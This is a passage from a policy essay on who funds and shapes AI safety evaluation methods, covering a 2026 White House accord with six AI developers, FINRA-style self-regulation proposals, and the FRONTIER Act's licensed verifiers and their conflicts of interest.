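Public records made the studies of 3GPP and the IETF possible, but those studies do not test whether disclosure also discourages companies from seeking undue influence. A participant who knows that rivals will read a proposal has a reason to defend it on technical grounds. However, the tobacco industry still built its preferred smoking method through meetings that outsiders knew about.

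Standards bodies could publish a short list with each document of who supplied the data, the compute and the staff who wrote it. NIST already requires consortium members to name everyone who takes part, so it has much of this information. A company might object to revealing which datasets it owns, but NIST could publish only the type of contribution.

### Self-regulation after the White House accord

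Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards and good practice.

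The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies under audit could use their meetings to write the method an external auditor needs. Unless the companies admit other participants, the meetings would fail Circular A-119's tests of openness and balance.

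The US administration may give the AI industry a larger role in oversight. In July it was considering an independent body to vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The body would be based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers and answers to a government regulator. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

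Supporters of self-regulation include Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. The companies know their models best, and they can change a voluntary test faster than Congress can change a law.

Critics doubt that companies will write strict rules for themselves. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set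 by the government, not by AI companies.

One proposal would separate the companies' money from the choice of method. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI advisor, and two co-authors, says a body modelled on FINRA could work, but compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, though the article notes a concern that the public members' own conflicts of interest can shift the board's priorities.

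They therefore want only neutral, non-industry money to pay for specifications of what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment instead, perhaps through MLCommons. This would remove the companies' most direct influence. But equipment can also affect a method, as the security sensors behind EPSS and the smoking machines behind the ISO tar test did. The rule would also need to cover staff time, since a company could lend the specification writers an engineer instead of giving them money.

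### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would make the largest AI developers hire a licensed verifier to judge how well they manage catastrophic risks. It would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

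Under the July text, each would-be verifier proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. An Under Secretary of Commerce grants a licence only if the plan is adequate and the applicant has shown that it is independent of the AI industry. Verifiers must also report their funding sources and revenue and check their staff for conflicts of interest. They can lose their licence if they stop being independent, if their methods become obsolete or if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected.

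Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praised the bill for setting one public standard while letting competing verifiers improve their methods. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also thought it wise to keep detailed technical standards out of the law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI audits, welcomed the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but wanted further improvements, according to Capitol Releases.

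Competition between verifiers could also let a developer choose a lenient method. Suppose five verifiers have equally defensible methods, and each would pass a borderline model half the time, independently of the others. If the developer can predict the results, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one verifier that will pass the model. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, and the government can order a further assessment to check a verifier's findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' independence.

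The rules on payment are less complete. The bill separately requires yearly audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. For licensed verifiers, the bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations. A verifier's funding report might not include free compute, model credits or borrowed staff unless those regulations require it.

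The bill would make one in-kind contribution mandatory by requiring a developer to give its verifier timely access to the records, staff and systems needed for the assessment. The verifier would have to describe any important limits on that access. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first, as it might under a private agreement. Developers would have to publish the reports within 30 days, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

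Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without that protection, few organisations might accept the work. But the Supreme Court relied on the threat of damages to make ASME police its volunteers, and under the Act that pressure would have to come mostly from the licence.

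Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so companies may choose their auditors before Congress passes any rules on auditor independence.

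A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Those evaluators would not depend on fees from the companies they test. The government would still have to recruit them, and expertise in testing advanced models is concentrated in the private sector. If the government borrowed engineers from AI companies, the choice of method could again depend on contributed staff.
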